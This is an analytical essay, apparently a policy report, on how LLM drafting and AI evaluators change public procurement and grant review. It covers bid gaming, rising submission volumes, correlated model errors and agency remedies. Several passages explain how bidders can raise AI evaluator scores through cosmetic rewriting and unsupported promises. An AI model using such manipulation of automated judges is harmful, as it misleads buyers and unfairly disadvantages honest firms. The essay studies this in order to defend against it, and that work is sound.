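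An invented procurement example can use the same numbers, with an agency that scores a technical essay and a set of answers to scenario questions. An hour of real planning adds 2 points to each score. An hour spent tuning the essay for the AI evaluator adds 3 points to the essay alone, and an hour spent polishing stock answers adds 3 points to the scenarios alone. If only the essay counts, the firm gains most by tuning it. If both count equally, an hour of planning adds 4 points in total and an hour of tuning or polishing adds 3, so the firm plans, even though planning isn't the quickest way to raise either score.

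The agency can choose weights that make planning worthwhile, because replacing planning with other work would take the firm longer. If the firm gave up an hour of planning, it would need two thirds of an hour of tuning and two thirds of an hour of polishing to regain the lost points, or 80 minutes in total.

Now suppose that an LLM raises both kinds of gaming to 5 points an hour. The firm can replace an hour of planning with 24 minutes of each kind and use the remaining 12 minutes to score more points, so no weighting can make planning worthwhile any longer. The tipping point in this example is 4 points an hour.

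An agency past the tipping point has to look at different evidence, because a more complicated formula for scoring the same evidence wouldn't help. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any scoring rule can induce a particular mix of effort, a simple weighted sum can too, provided that better essays or answers never lower the score.

In the model, firms know how their effort affects the score and allocate it optimally. Gaming and planning also add to the same total, so more gaming always raises the score. This may be wrong for prose, because once an essay is clear and matches the solicitation, further tuning may add very little. If an LLM can do all the useful tuning in one hour instead of twenty, the firm has nineteen more hours for planning.

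In the rewriting experiments, even ten rounds of cosmetic edits raised scores only slightly, which suggests a limit to what firms can gain from them. There may be less of a limit on unsupported promises, because a firm can always add another one. How the agency uses the score also matters. A firm that only has to pass a compliance check can stop once it is confident of passing, but a firm that has to outscore its rivals has no obvious stopping point.

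### Engineers or bid writers?

Over several years, firms also choose how much to invest in winning contracts and how much in carrying them out well. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard account of what happens when a buyer can measure only some of what it wants. In its opening example, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores has reason to spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking and more on the skills that the tests cover.

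The same reasoning applies to a building contractor. A homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. In the model, a contractor who is paid extra for speed shifts all attention to speed. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured qualities, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no reward for speed.

In less extreme cases, the answer depends on whether the two tasks compete for effort. If measurement error isn't a concern, the best reward for the measured task is:

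B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are how much the buyer gains from a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. The fraction, which comes from the supplier's costs, is how much unmeasured effort the supplier gives up for each extra unit of measured effort.

Suppose, for illustration, that an hour spent on clearer bids is worth 1 to a buyer and an hour of engineering is worth 3. If each hour on bids takes half an hour away from engineering, its net value is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the buyer shouldn't reward the writing. But the two tasks can also help each other. A firm that drafts a careful schedule may discover that two tasks need the same engineer in the same month and hire a second one. If each hour of writing leads to an extra quarter of an hour of engineering, the best reward is 1 + 0.75 = 1.75, which is more than the writing is worth by itself.

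The comparison with procurement is loose, because an agency has to choose between bidders and can't just pay them all a fixed wage. Suppliers also have other reasons to do good work, such as their record on past contracts. A defence firm won't dismiss its engineers because an AI evaluator scores fluent prose highly, but a firm with one vacancy might hire a proposal specialist instead of an engineer. The agencies that buy from that firm would then get slightly worse work, even if they ranked every bid correctly.

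### Cheap bids and crowded contests

LLMs also make it cheaper to enter a competition. In a hypothetical example, the winner gets 100, every bidder has an equal chance, and firms keep entering until bidding is no longer profitable. Ten firms enter if a bid costs 10, and fifty enter if it costs 2.

Total spending on bids is 100 in both cases, because new entrants spend what the other firms save. This requires a large supply of firms that can enter. If only fifteen firms could do the work, all fifteen would bid at a cost of 2 each, for a total of only 30. Many government orders are closer to the fifteen-firm case, because they are open only to firms that already hold an umbrella agreement.

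The agency's workload changes much more. If it has 200 hours for evaluation, it can spend 20 hours on each of ten bids but only 4 hours on each of fifty. Suppose that the standard deviation of evaluators' errors is half that of bid quality when they spend 20 hours per bid, and that the variance of their errors is inversely proportional to the time spent. The correlation between score and quality then drops from 0.89 with ten bids to 0.67 with fifty.

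The agency can still end up with a better winner. If the extra forty firms are as good on average as the first ten, the winner's average quality rises from 1.38 to 1.50 standard deviations above the average firm, because the best of fifty is usually better than the best of ten. But if none of the extra forty could do the work, the figure falls to 1.03 at best, because evaluators have spent most of their time on those firms' bids. The second outcome seems more likely when bids become cheaper. A firm with a 3% chance of winning 100 would bid if it cost 2, but not if it cost 10.

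### Are agencies receiving more bids?

The most dramatic figure comes from Anil Chaudhry, a senior adviser at the US Department of Transportation. He told a conference in October 2026 that the government used to get "maybe 10 responses" to a request and now gets 500, "because everybody puts it in a chatbot" (Wilkinson, 2026, *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies*). These numbers come from a remark on stage rather than a count. They also combine requests for proposals with requests for information, which agencies use for market research. Answering a request for information doesn't lead directly to a contract and takes much less commitment than submitting a bid.

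The European Research Council received 7,710 applications for its 2027 Starting Grants, up from 4,807 in the previous round, according to Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026). With at most 373 grants available, the projected success rate fell from 8.8% to 4.8%. AI made applications easier to write, but the council had also extended eligibility from researchers two to seven years past their doctorate to anyone within ten years of it. The figures don't separate the two effects.

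UKRI says some of its funding calls attract very high numbers of applications. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) reports that people partly blame AI for this, but that tighter budgets have also left researchers competing for fewer opportunities.

Many procurement competitions attract too few bidders. Almost half of Czech public contracts for information technology drew only one bid in the third quarter of 2026, Dolejš reported in *Téměř polovina českých ICT zakázek končí s jedinou nabídkou*. In October 2026 the OECD listed single-bid contracts as a warning sign of weak competition, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *Fewer bidders can make public contracts harder for businesses and taxpayers*. A sole bidder has no rival to outscore, so neither the bidders' dilemma nor the volume problem applies. If lower bid-writing costs brought in a second capable firm, the buyer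 would probably gain.

The volume problem is therefore most plausible where many firms are eligible and bids are short, as in small purchases of software or consulting. It is much less plausible for a weapons system that three companies can build.

### More bids, more machine reading

A crowded competition gives an agency a strong reason to use AI. In the example with fifty bids, software that could reliably remove the forty hopeless ones would let evaluators spend 20 hours on each remaining bid again. But bidders would then have to get past the software before any person read their bids, so writing for the machine would become more valuable.

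If firms automated their bids in response and the cost fell from 2 to 1, free entry would bring in a hundred bidders, leaving the agency 2 hours for each. The agency would then need the software even more, so each side's use of AI would give the other a reason to use more.

Recruiters interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (2026) described a similar loop. As more candidates used AI to improve their applications, recruiters had more to read and felt a greater need to filter applications with AI. Some recruiters relied on gut instinct instead and became suspicious of applications that matched the job description too closely. AI evaluators rewarded this resemblance in the cover-letter experiments, so text that helps an applicant pass an AI screen could count against them when a person reads it. Firms that expect a person to read the whole bid would therefore have less reason to write for an AI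 evaluator.

British research funding offers a recent example of the agency's side of the loop. In July 2026, UKRI named AI as one way to speed up its funding decisions, alongside changes to peer review and limits on demand (Times Higher Education, *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions*, 2026). In September, Times Higher Education reported that software had rejected half of the applications to a cybersecurity research call before any person saw them (*AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm*, 2026). In October, it reported that CRANE, the funder that ran the call, had promised to reassess every application after a backlash (*Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed*, 2026).

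The reversal suggests that public pressure can interrupt the loop, at least when applicants find out what happened. Nothing in the reports indicates that applicants had gamed the software, but a rule that rejects half the applications unread gives the next round an obvious reason to try.

### Waste and worse choices can come apart

Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, distinguish the resources a race consumes from its effect on who wins. In their model, an employer sees each applicant's work history and can also ask for a report, such as a cover letter or a take-home task. Applicants can inflate their reports, some far more easily than others.

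As this ability becomes more uneven among applicants with the same work history, the benefit of asking for reports shrinks towards zero. Qian and Yu show that this holds for every hiring rule, including those that use lotteries. In the limit, the employer should choose on work history alone.

An employer who doesn't care how much effort applicants spend would hire almost the same people, but might still demand the reports. Applicants could then waste nearly as much effort as the job is worth to them. In procurement, this would be an agency that requires 35-page technical essays and then chooses on past performance. Requiring the essays wouldn't make its choice any worse, but the bidders would have wasted their effort writing them.

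Qian and Yu assume that, among applicants with the same work history, skill at inflating reports is unrelated to skill at the job. They think this is plausible for surgeons, since being good at polishing a résumé with AI needn't mean being good at operating. It is less plausible for a firm bidding to build software, where skill with AI may be part of what the agency wants. They also acknowledge evidence that AI helps weaker applicants most, which would violate the assumption by making less skilled applicants better at inflating their reports.

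Selection can also get worse even as bidders waste less effort. In Galdin and Silbert's simulated freelance market, employers made worse hires without written proposals, but the combined gains of employers and freelancers fell by only 1%, partly because nobody had to spend time writing. Firms bidding for public contracts wouldn't get that saving while agencies kept scoring written proposals, because they would keep paying to improve them.

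## Could AI readers make bids better?

Competition pushes bidders to write whatever wins. If AI evaluators reward clear answers, consistent figures and promises that a firm can keep, that pressure could leave buyers better informed than they were when only people read bids.

### Clearer text or a lost signal?

Headings that let software find each answer also help people. Whether readers benefit when writers get help with their writing depends on why readers valued good writing.

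*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) describes two possibilities. On the "clarity view", good writing helps an employer understand the facts about a candidate, so a writing aid should lead to better decisions. On the "signaling view", good writing is itself evidence of ability, so an aid makes candidates harder to tell apart, and employers should end up disappointed. Both views predict that candidates who get help will find more work, but they differ on how well those candidates will then do the job.

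The researchers tested this on a large online labour market in June and July 2021. As 480,948 people signed up, the website gave a random half of them a tool that underlined errors in their profiles and suggested corrections. Among the 195,000 or so who completed a profile and won approval, those with the tool were 8% more likely to find work in their first month, though this was a rise from only about 3.1% to 3.3%. Employers privately rated their work 8.84 out of 10 on average, almost exactly the same as the control group's. In a revised version of the paper, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2023) also found no significant change in hours worked or in how often employers rehired people. (Van Inwegen now publishes as Wiles.)

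This supports the clarity view, but the ratings could reveal only a large difference in quality. Only about 7% of the hires in the group with the tool were extra ones, so even poor extra hires would barely have moved the average. The researchers calculated that their results would be very unlikely if the extra workers had been one standard deviation worse, or 2.3 points out of 10. A shortfall of one point would have been easy to miss. The experiment also enrolled only new users, over five weeks, so employers had little chance to learn that good spelling now meant less. On Freelancer.com, employers did learn to give tailored text less weight once anyone could generate it.

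A bigger limit is that the result may not hold for a tool that can make weak candidates convincing. The researchers explain their result with a model in which strong candidates can show their strength by writing a good résumé, but weak candidates can't write a convincing one however hard they try. Suppose five strong firms and five weak ones bid for a contract, and only two of the strong firms write clearly. The buyer can identify two good firms. If a writing aid helps two more strong firms explain themselves, the buyer can identify four. But if an LLM writes an equally convincing bid for all ten, the buyer has to guess which firms are strong.

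The 2021 tool fits the model's assumption fairly well, because it only suggested improvements to text that people had already written. Today's LLMs can write the whole document, including a description of an approach the firm never had. The researchers predicted in 2023 that algorithmic assistance would likely "ruin" writing as a signal.

*Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025) tested the effect of offering employers an AI-written first draft of a job post. The offer raised an employer's chance of posting a job by 19% and cut the time spent writing by 44%, but the number of hires didn't rise. The posts were more generic, and some came from employers who weren't serious about hiring. The losses per post, mostly in jobseekers' time, were six times the value of the time employers saved.

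MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts* describes employers typing a two-sentence summary, from which GPT-3.5 wrote the post. Most employers who used the draft didn't edit it. The draft might describe an experienced go-getter with a background in software engineering, where an employer would have asked for four years' experience and named the programming languages. An LLM given only two sentences has to fill the rest with generalities. A firm that gives it a staffing plan and the lessons of its last contract may well get a clearer bid.

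Recruiters in a Dutch experiment seem to have cared about the same distinction. According to SUFE's university newsletter piece *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market* (2026), ChatGPT mainly polished generic parts of the letters, such as introductions and closings, while recruiters focused on personal motivation and clear writing. The letters improved on average, but applicants were no more likely to get a job.

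### Small firms and second languages

Drafting with AI should most help the firms that find writing hardest, such as small firms with no bid department and firms whose staff work in a second language. Research papers offer some evidence for this. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared scientists' output before and after their abstracts first showed signs of LLM use. Depending on the online archive, output rose by 43% to 89% for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions and by 24% to 46% for researchers with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. Scientists may start using LLMs when they are about to publish more anyway, but that wouldn't obviously explain the difference between the groups.

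Firms that write more will not necessarily win more. In the résumé experiment, the tool improved spelling most for people outside the main English-speaking countries, but there was no sign that it raised their chances of finding work more than other people's. Jobseekers from the English-speaking countries remained about twice as likely to find work. Employers presumably cared about other things too, and a small firm without a security clearance or a record of similar contracts will find that buyers do as well.

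Making bids easier to write could even work against small firms. Kusumegi and colleagues found that papers with more complex prose were more likely to be published if they were written without an LLM, but less likely if they were written with one. They warn that editors who can no longer judge papers by their writing may rely on authors' reputations and institutions instead. If agencies respond in the same way, small firms will find it harder to win contracts, even though bids will be easier to write.

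Saema Jaffer, who works in public procurement, writes in *Slowing Down Public Sector AI Adoption* that automated first drafts are an easy way to help small and medium-sized firms bid. But Jaffer expects most of these firms to rely on the same tools, which would leave buyers with a narrower range of ideas and fewer creative solutions.

Jaffer offers no measurements, though studies of rewritten papers and grant proposals found that they became more alike. How much a buyer loses depends on whether the LLM chooses the solution or only describes it. Suppose four firms have four different plans for running a help desk, and easier drafting brings in six more firms that all propose the LLM's standard plan. The buyer then has five plans to choose from instead of four. If the original four firms also switch to the standard plan, the buyer has only one. New bidders with unoriginal ideas therefore do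 little harm to variety unless established firms also give up their own ideas. Those firms would have a reason to do so if an AI evaluator scored the standard plan highest.

### A reader that checks everything

A long bid may state the number of engineers in the technical section, the schedule and the price, and a busy official may not notice if the figures differ. Software can compare every claim with every other. A firm that expects this has a reason to make its plan consistent before it bids.

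The largest trial of AI reviewing took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote a clearly labelled review of each of 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under a dollar per paper. The reviews contained no scores and did not replace human reviewers. The researchers then collected 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members, each about a single AI or human review.

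Respondents rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. The biggest difference was in identifying technical errors, where the AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher on a scale from −2 to 2. But respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors of their own, by 0.22 points, and to overemphasise minor issues, by 0.38. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly. These are the opinions of people who chose to respond. As Hatzel and colleagues point out, a favourable opinion of a review also doesn't show that the review reached the same judgement as a human reviewer.

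Biswas and colleagues also ran a test that didn't depend on opinions, in which an LLM planted 783 errors in copies of published papers, one in each copy. The full system caught 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt. It was best at catching errors of correctness (76%) and worst at catching errors about a paper's significance (45%). The stage that looked for problems with significance had found 53% of the significance errors, so the system dropped some of them when it compiled the final review. An official who reads only an AI summary of a bid could miss information in the same way.

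Strict AI reading might lead people to do better work. Google has developed a tool that reads a paper in sections, uses more computing power on the difficult ones, and reports possible errors to the authors before they submit. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on 29 known errors in mathematics and computer science papers. The tool found 26, while a single request to the same underlying model found 16.

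Authors then used the tool before submitting to ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* (Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that drew 869 responses. Among authors with experimental results, 31% said the feedback had prompted them to run new experiments. Among those whose papers contained theory, 35% said it had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. This work went into the research itself, not just its presentation, though the authors were reporting to the tool's developers, and human reviewers might have noticed the gaps too. The papers were written for those human reviewers, so a private check can improve a document even if no AI scores it later.

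The tool raised many false alarms. Only 65% of the ICML authors who responded, and 56% at a theory conference, thought its feedback was mostly or entirely factual. False alarms do less harm when a person can check them quickly. If software reports that a bid lists eleven staff on page 6 and nine on page 30, an official can look at both pages, which is much easier than checking a bare score of 7 out of 10. An official who doesn't look may hold an invented contradiction against a good firm.

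Consistency checks also favour vague bids. A firm that gives staff numbers can contradict itself, a risk it avoids by promising "sufficient experienced staff" throughout. A stricter reader will improve bids only if it marks firms down for omitting details as well as for getting them wrong.

### How reliable are people?

AI evaluators could be unreliable and still be better than human ones. Hatzel and colleagues found that different people's scores for the same paper had a correlation of only 0.264, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. They cite a correlation of 0.18 for another conference.

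Committees are more consistent than individuals, but they still often disagree. In 2021 the organisers of the NeurIPS conference sent a random tenth of their submissions to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on whether to accept 23% of the 882 papers analysed, compared with 35% if decisions had been random. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

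The two committees agreed least about the top papers. One picked 29 for special presentations and the other picked 25, but only three were on both lists. An agency that has to choose a single winner faces a similar problem, although bids are easier to compare than papers on unrelated topics because they answer the same solicitation.

The usual reply is that separate human errors partly cancel when a panel averages its scores. If two people's scores correlate at r and their errors are independent, the average scores of two panels of k people correlate at:

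kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r at 0.264, the formula gives a correlation between panels' average scores of 0.52 for panels of three and 0.59 for panels of four. The NeurIPS committees' average scores correlated at about 0.58. The close match is partly luck, because r comes from a different conference, but the comparison shows how much averaging can help.

Averaging the scores of several AI evaluators helps less than averaging those of several people, because AI evaluators tend to make the same mistakes. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but at only 0.15 with human scores. The correlation between two human reviewers is about as low as 0.15, so a single AI reviewer may be no worse than a single person.

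In an invented example, a person's score and an AI evaluator's score each correlate at 0.5 with a bid's true quality. Different people's errors are independent, so two people's scores correlate at 0.25. All AI evaluators share a third of the variance in their errors, so two AI scores correlate at 0.5. These two correlations between evaluators are close to the real ones. The table shows how well an average score tracks quality.

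| Evaluators averaged | People | AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The agency does no better with any number of AI evaluators than it would with three people. The example favors people, who also share some errors, such as a bias toward well-known firms. Evaluators who settle a rating by discussion may also copy each other's mistakes.

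Mixing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both answered wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

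Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which 20 employers each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the employers ranked applicants at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen LLM, about 20% got none. Many of them may have been weak candidates any sensible employer would reject, so the 20% is not an error rate.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Post-training made the models better at picking applicants whose skills and experience matched the job. But it also made them less likely to pick older applicants, and the share of applicants whom all ten models rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%.

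A firm that loses a contract because one official misread its bid may do better at the next agency. If every agency uses similar models, the firm may lose one contract after another because of the same misreading. Shared errors are also easier to exploit, because a rewrite that raises a bid's score with one model often raises it with others.

None of this is an argument against adding one AI evaluator to a human panel. In the invented example, three people and one AI evaluator do as well as four people, because the AI's errors are unrelated to the people's. A second AI evaluator would add less. The benefit also shrinks if people read the AI's opinion before forming their own. NeurIPS (2026) has designed an experiment that could show how much this matters. For each paper, it randomly assigns reviewers to work alone, with an LLM they can question freely, or with an LLM and more structured guidance.

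### Promises that enter the contract

An LLM reduces the work of writing a promise but not the cost of keeping it. If a promise in a bid becomes a term of the contract, a capable firm can make it at little cost, while a weak firm risks a penalty. Easier writing doesn't remove that difference in cost, which is what made schooling informative in Spence's example.

The penalty has to be large enough, though. Suppose a firm can raise its chance of winning from 25% to 30% by promising a response time that it can't meet. If the contract would bring a profit of 100, the promise is worth 5. The firm risks a penalty only if it wins, which happens 30% of the time, and the agency enforces the term. If the agency enforces it half the time, a penalty above 33 is enough to deter the firm. If the agency enforces it one time in ten, the penalty has to exceed 167, which is more than the profit from the contract.

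Binding terms therefore work best when the agency can measure what the firm promised and is willing to act if the firm doesn't deliver it. They work less well when replacing the supplier would cost the agency more than tolerating poor service. They may not deter a firm close to bankruptcy at all, since it has little left to lose.

Honest firms also have reason to check what an LLM writes for them. Jaffer points out that an unchecked bid could easily lead to a contract with commitments the bidder can't deliver. Jaffer would have bidders confirm that they have verified everything an AI tool produced and that the bid is a firm offer. That would give the firm's engineers a reason to read the draft before it goes out, and they might remove a promise nobody had meant to make.

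None of this applies to vague text. A contract could include the phrase "a highly experienced team" word for word without committing the firm to anything an official can measure. According to Edwards, much of what evaluators assess isn't part of the offer, so a firm can earn credit for it without taking on any obligation.

Making bids binding could encourage vagueness. A cautious firm that knows the agency will hold it to every number may change "eleven people on the day shift" to "appropriate staffing". Software could help by listing which promises include a number, a date or a named person, since models are already good at extracting simple facts. But if the evaluation gives specific and vague promises the same credit, even a firm that intends to supply eleven people is safer writing "appropriate staffing".

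## What can agencies do to keep bids informative?

Agencies can give specific bids an advantage over vague ones by changing what they ask for, how much each part of a bid counts, and who reads the bid first. Nobody seems to have measured whether such changes keep contract bids informative, so the evidence comes from economic theory, procurement law, and the research funders and scientific conferences that have already had to respond to AI-written submissions.

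### Judging more than the writing

The most direct remedy is for agencies to rely less on prose. Past performance is usually the cheapest alternative, since the firm has already done the work and its customers can describe the result. But an LLM can write a flattering account of an old contract, so an agency will learn more by phoning the customer than by reading the account.

Relying on past performance has the drawback of favouring incumbents. An agency can treat a new firm's missing record as neutral, but a firm with a good rating still has the advantage, and the new firm can't build a record without winning contracts. Agencies can reduce this problem by counting private work, smaller contracts and the records of individual staff, but they can't remove it, because a long record is better evidence than a short one.

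Oral presentations test whether a firm understands what it has written. Agencies already use them in large purchases, including the cloud contract that Salient lost. The closest documented attempt to check AI-written text through speech comes from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Its programme committee worries that AI lets people write papers on important open problems without understanding them. Authors submitting to the 2027 conference therefore have to send a 20- to 30-minute video explaining each paper. STOC allows AI to help with the slides, but an author has to appear on screen and give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

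A video of an author explaining a proof is evidence that the author worked it out, because explaining it is much harder for someone who didn't. But an author can read out a script that an LLM wrote, and viewers can't interrupt a recording to ask questions. An agency that hears bidders live can ask, for example, why a night shift needs four people, and can insist that the future project manager answers. Live presentations do favor confident speakers, and they may disadvantage people working in a second language, whom AI drafting was supposed to help.

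Presentations also take evaluators' time. In November 2026, STOC's public list showed 1,665 submissions. At 25 minutes each, the videos would run for almost 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members. An agency with 12 bidders can hear them all, but one with 500 would have to choose whom to hear, probably based on the written bids.

In a demonstration, a firm shows its product working or solves a problem while officials watch. With paid prototypes, the agency pays a few finalists to build a small version of what it wants. The earlier example with twelve bidders gives a rough idea of when prototypes are worth the money. If gaming gains vary twice as much as quality, choosing on text alone produces a winner 0.73 standard deviations better than the average bidder. Suppose the agency instead ignores the text and pays four randomly chosen firms for prototypes. If prototype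 scores have a correlation of 0.89 with quality, the winner will be 0.92 standard deviations above average.

Prototypes from random finalists can beat badly gamed essays from everyone. But if gaming gains vary only half as much as quality, the essays give 1.46 and the lottery is much worse. The two methods break even when the correlation between essay scores and quality is about 0.57. In practice, an agency would use the written bids to pick the finalists, which should beat drawing lots as long as the bids still contain some information about quality.

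Four prototypes at $250,000 each would add little more than 1% to the cost of an $80 million contract, but would triple the cost of a $500,000 one. Prototypes also suit software better than guard services. A firm can put its best engineers on the prototype and other people on the contract, so the agency still needs to write the engineers' names into the contract. AI assistance matters less in a prototype than in a written proposal, because a firm that builds a good prototype with an LLM can use the same LLM to do the job.

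### Giving text less weight

An agency that keeps written essays can give them less weight. In the earlier example from Frankel and Kartik, a buyer who keeps re-estimating the right weight for a gamed score ends up at 0.68. Their main result is that the buyer does better by committing in advance to a lower weight than the data will later seem to justify.

The table uses the same example, in which quality and gaming ability vary equally and are unrelated. The last column shows the average squared gap between the buyer's estimate of a firm's quality and its true quality, scaled so that ignoring the text gives 1.

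| Buyer's policy | Weight on the text | Correlation of text with quality | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take scores at face value | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Re-estimate until the weight settles | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Commit to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Ignore the text | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The bottom row follows from the model, although it looks odd. If a buyer promised not to use the text to judge bids, bidders would have no reason to game it, so the text would reveal quality perfectly.

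The buyer is already making the best use of the text at a weight of 0.68, so a small cut below that adds very little error while reducing gaming. At 0.59, the error from muddled text has fallen from 0.32 to 0.26, while the error from underusing the text has risen from zero to 0.03. Cutting much further would add more error than it removed.

Keeping the promise is harder. At a weight of 0.59, firms game their text less, and a buyer who sees that text would then prefer a weight of 0.74. If bidders expect the buyer to raise the weight, they will game the text more and the benefit disappears.

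US agencies are fairly well placed to keep a promise to discount essays, because they have to stick to the priorities they announced. The same rule stops them from quickly discounting essays that take little effort to write. Even so, a phrase like "significantly more important than price" leaves an official plenty of room to reward essays.

Giving essays less weight matters only if something else also counts toward the award, since halving every essay score leaves the order of bidders unchanged. In practice, an agency would have to pay a smaller premium for a better-rated essay than the Air Force's $7.4 million, or let other evidence count for more. Frankel and Kartik suggest cutting weight most where manipulation is easiest. In their example, a credit score should rely relatively more on the length of someone's credit history, which is hard to change, and less on how much of their credit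 they are using this month. Similarly, an agency would give less weight to a firm's account of its "understanding" and more to the people it commits.

In this example, committing cuts the error by only about 9% compared with re-estimating. The reduction can be much larger when weak firms are better at gaming the evaluator, and cosmetic editing of rejected papers suggests that this is possible.

An agency that acts alone may not get even the 9%. If firms write one style of bid for the whole government, they won't change that style when one agency gives the text less weight, and that agency will just make less use of the text than it should. Frankel and Kartik make the same point about colleges that use admissions tests. This suggests that a government-wide rule would work better than separate decisions by agencies.

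The advice can reverse when the buyer wants the skill that produces good gaming, as it might when hiring a firm to write public information, because a heavier weight reveals more of that skill. In the example, this happens when the skill makes up about 38% of what the buyer cares about. The buyer may also want a heavier weight if working on the bid makes firms plan better. Frankel and Kartik describe their model as deliberately stylised, so an agency should use it to decide which way to adjust the weight, but not by how much.

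### Limiting the number of submissions

A high volume of submissions gives agencies a reason to let software read them first, and caps can reduce that volume. NIH (2025) stopped accepting more than six applications per calendar year from any principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project, starting with its 25 September 2025 deadline. The cap covers new applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions, including those with several leaders, but exempts training and conference grants. NIH had evidence that AI tools had let investigators submit more than 40 applications in one round. The rule remains in effect, according to UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*.

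NIH acknowledged that relatively few investigators had averaged more than six applications a year. The cap therefore protects reviewers from a few extreme cases but does little to reduce the total number of applications.

Total monthly submissions to arXiv, a server where scientists post papers before peer review, rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, when they also generated almost 9,000 support tickets (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). On 1 October the server limited each submitter to two papers a month, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. Submissions that month still rose 4% to a record 42,152 (Times Higher Education, 2026, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*). Since monthly submissions had been growing by almost 3% on average for two years, the cap had no obvious effect in its first month. Submissions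 might have risen faster without it, but one month is too short to tell.

The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so the science blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by having different co-authors submit. It also burdens honest users. Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit ties the pace of published science to the time volunteer moderators have, and points out that even rejected submissions use up a scientist's allowance.

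STOC closed the co-author loophole by barring anyone from being an author of more than five submissions. The conference had received about 800 papers in each of the previous two years, and its committee expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new policies. It received 1,665, more than double the earlier figure, despite the cap, the compulsory video and a rule that every submission would be public. Submissions to two other theory conferences that the committee cites grew by 50% and 66%.

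A cap on submissions per person can't stop growth that comes from more people submitting. If the number of teams sending one paper each rises from 800 to 1,600 in a year, nobody reaches a limit of five. Contract competitions are an extreme case because a firm normally sends only one bid to each. A cap like STOC's would remove none of the bids from the fifty firms that swamp an agency in the earlier example. An annual limit per firm would reduce the number of bids, but it would also keep capable suppliers out of some contracts, and large firms could avoid it by bidding through subsidiaries.

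An agency with too many bidders would probably do better to run the competition in two stages, asking every firm for a short outline and only the most promising ones for full bids. This saves time for both the agency and the bidders. Because an LLM can write a two-page outline in seconds, the outline should consist mainly of facts that officials can check, such as similar contracts the firm has held and the name of the person who would run this one.

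### Keeping the human score independent

If gaming raises only the AI's score, comparing that score with a person's can expose it. Australia's planned scheme relies on this check, which catches large effects better than small ones. Suppose that, after correcting for the AI's tendency to give higher scores, the gap between the two scores for honest bids has a standard deviation of 1.5 on a ten-point scale. The agency reviews a bid again if the gap exceeds 2 points in either direction, which happens for about 18% of honest bids. If a firm gains 3 points by gaming the AI, the chance of a second review is about 75%. If it gains 0.45 points, the average in the rewriting experiment by Baumann and colleagues, the chance is only 20%.

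Small gains show up in averages. If every firm starts gaining 0.45 points, the average gap between AI and human scores across 200 bids moves by 0.45, whereas chance alone would typically move it by about 0.1. An agency should therefore track the average gap from one competition to the next, as well as checking individual bids. It first needs to know the normal gap, because AI evaluators tend to score more generously than humans. In a study by Baumann and colleagues, two AI models gave papers average scores of 7.3 and 6.1, while human reviewers averaged 4.3.

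Comparing a person's score with the AI's fails to catch gaming if the person sees the AI's score first. Suppose a bid deserves a 5, gaming has raised its AI score to 8, and a gap of 3 or more triggers a second look. A person who hasn't seen the AI's score gives the bid a 5, which triggers the second look. A person who has seen the 8 and moves a third of the way towards it gives the bid a 6. The gap is then 2, so nobody looks again, and the gaming has raised the human score too.

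How far AI output would sway evaluators is unknown, but it clearly can change what people write. In a trial at ICLR 2025 that Baumann and colleagues describe, 27% of reviewers who received AI feedback on their reviews updated them. Some of those changes were presumably improvements. An agency can keep that benefit by having evaluators record a score and a few written reasons before they open the AI's output, then letting them revise the score as long as the file shows both versions. George Mason University similarly recommends recording which AI findings the evaluators accepted and which they rejected.

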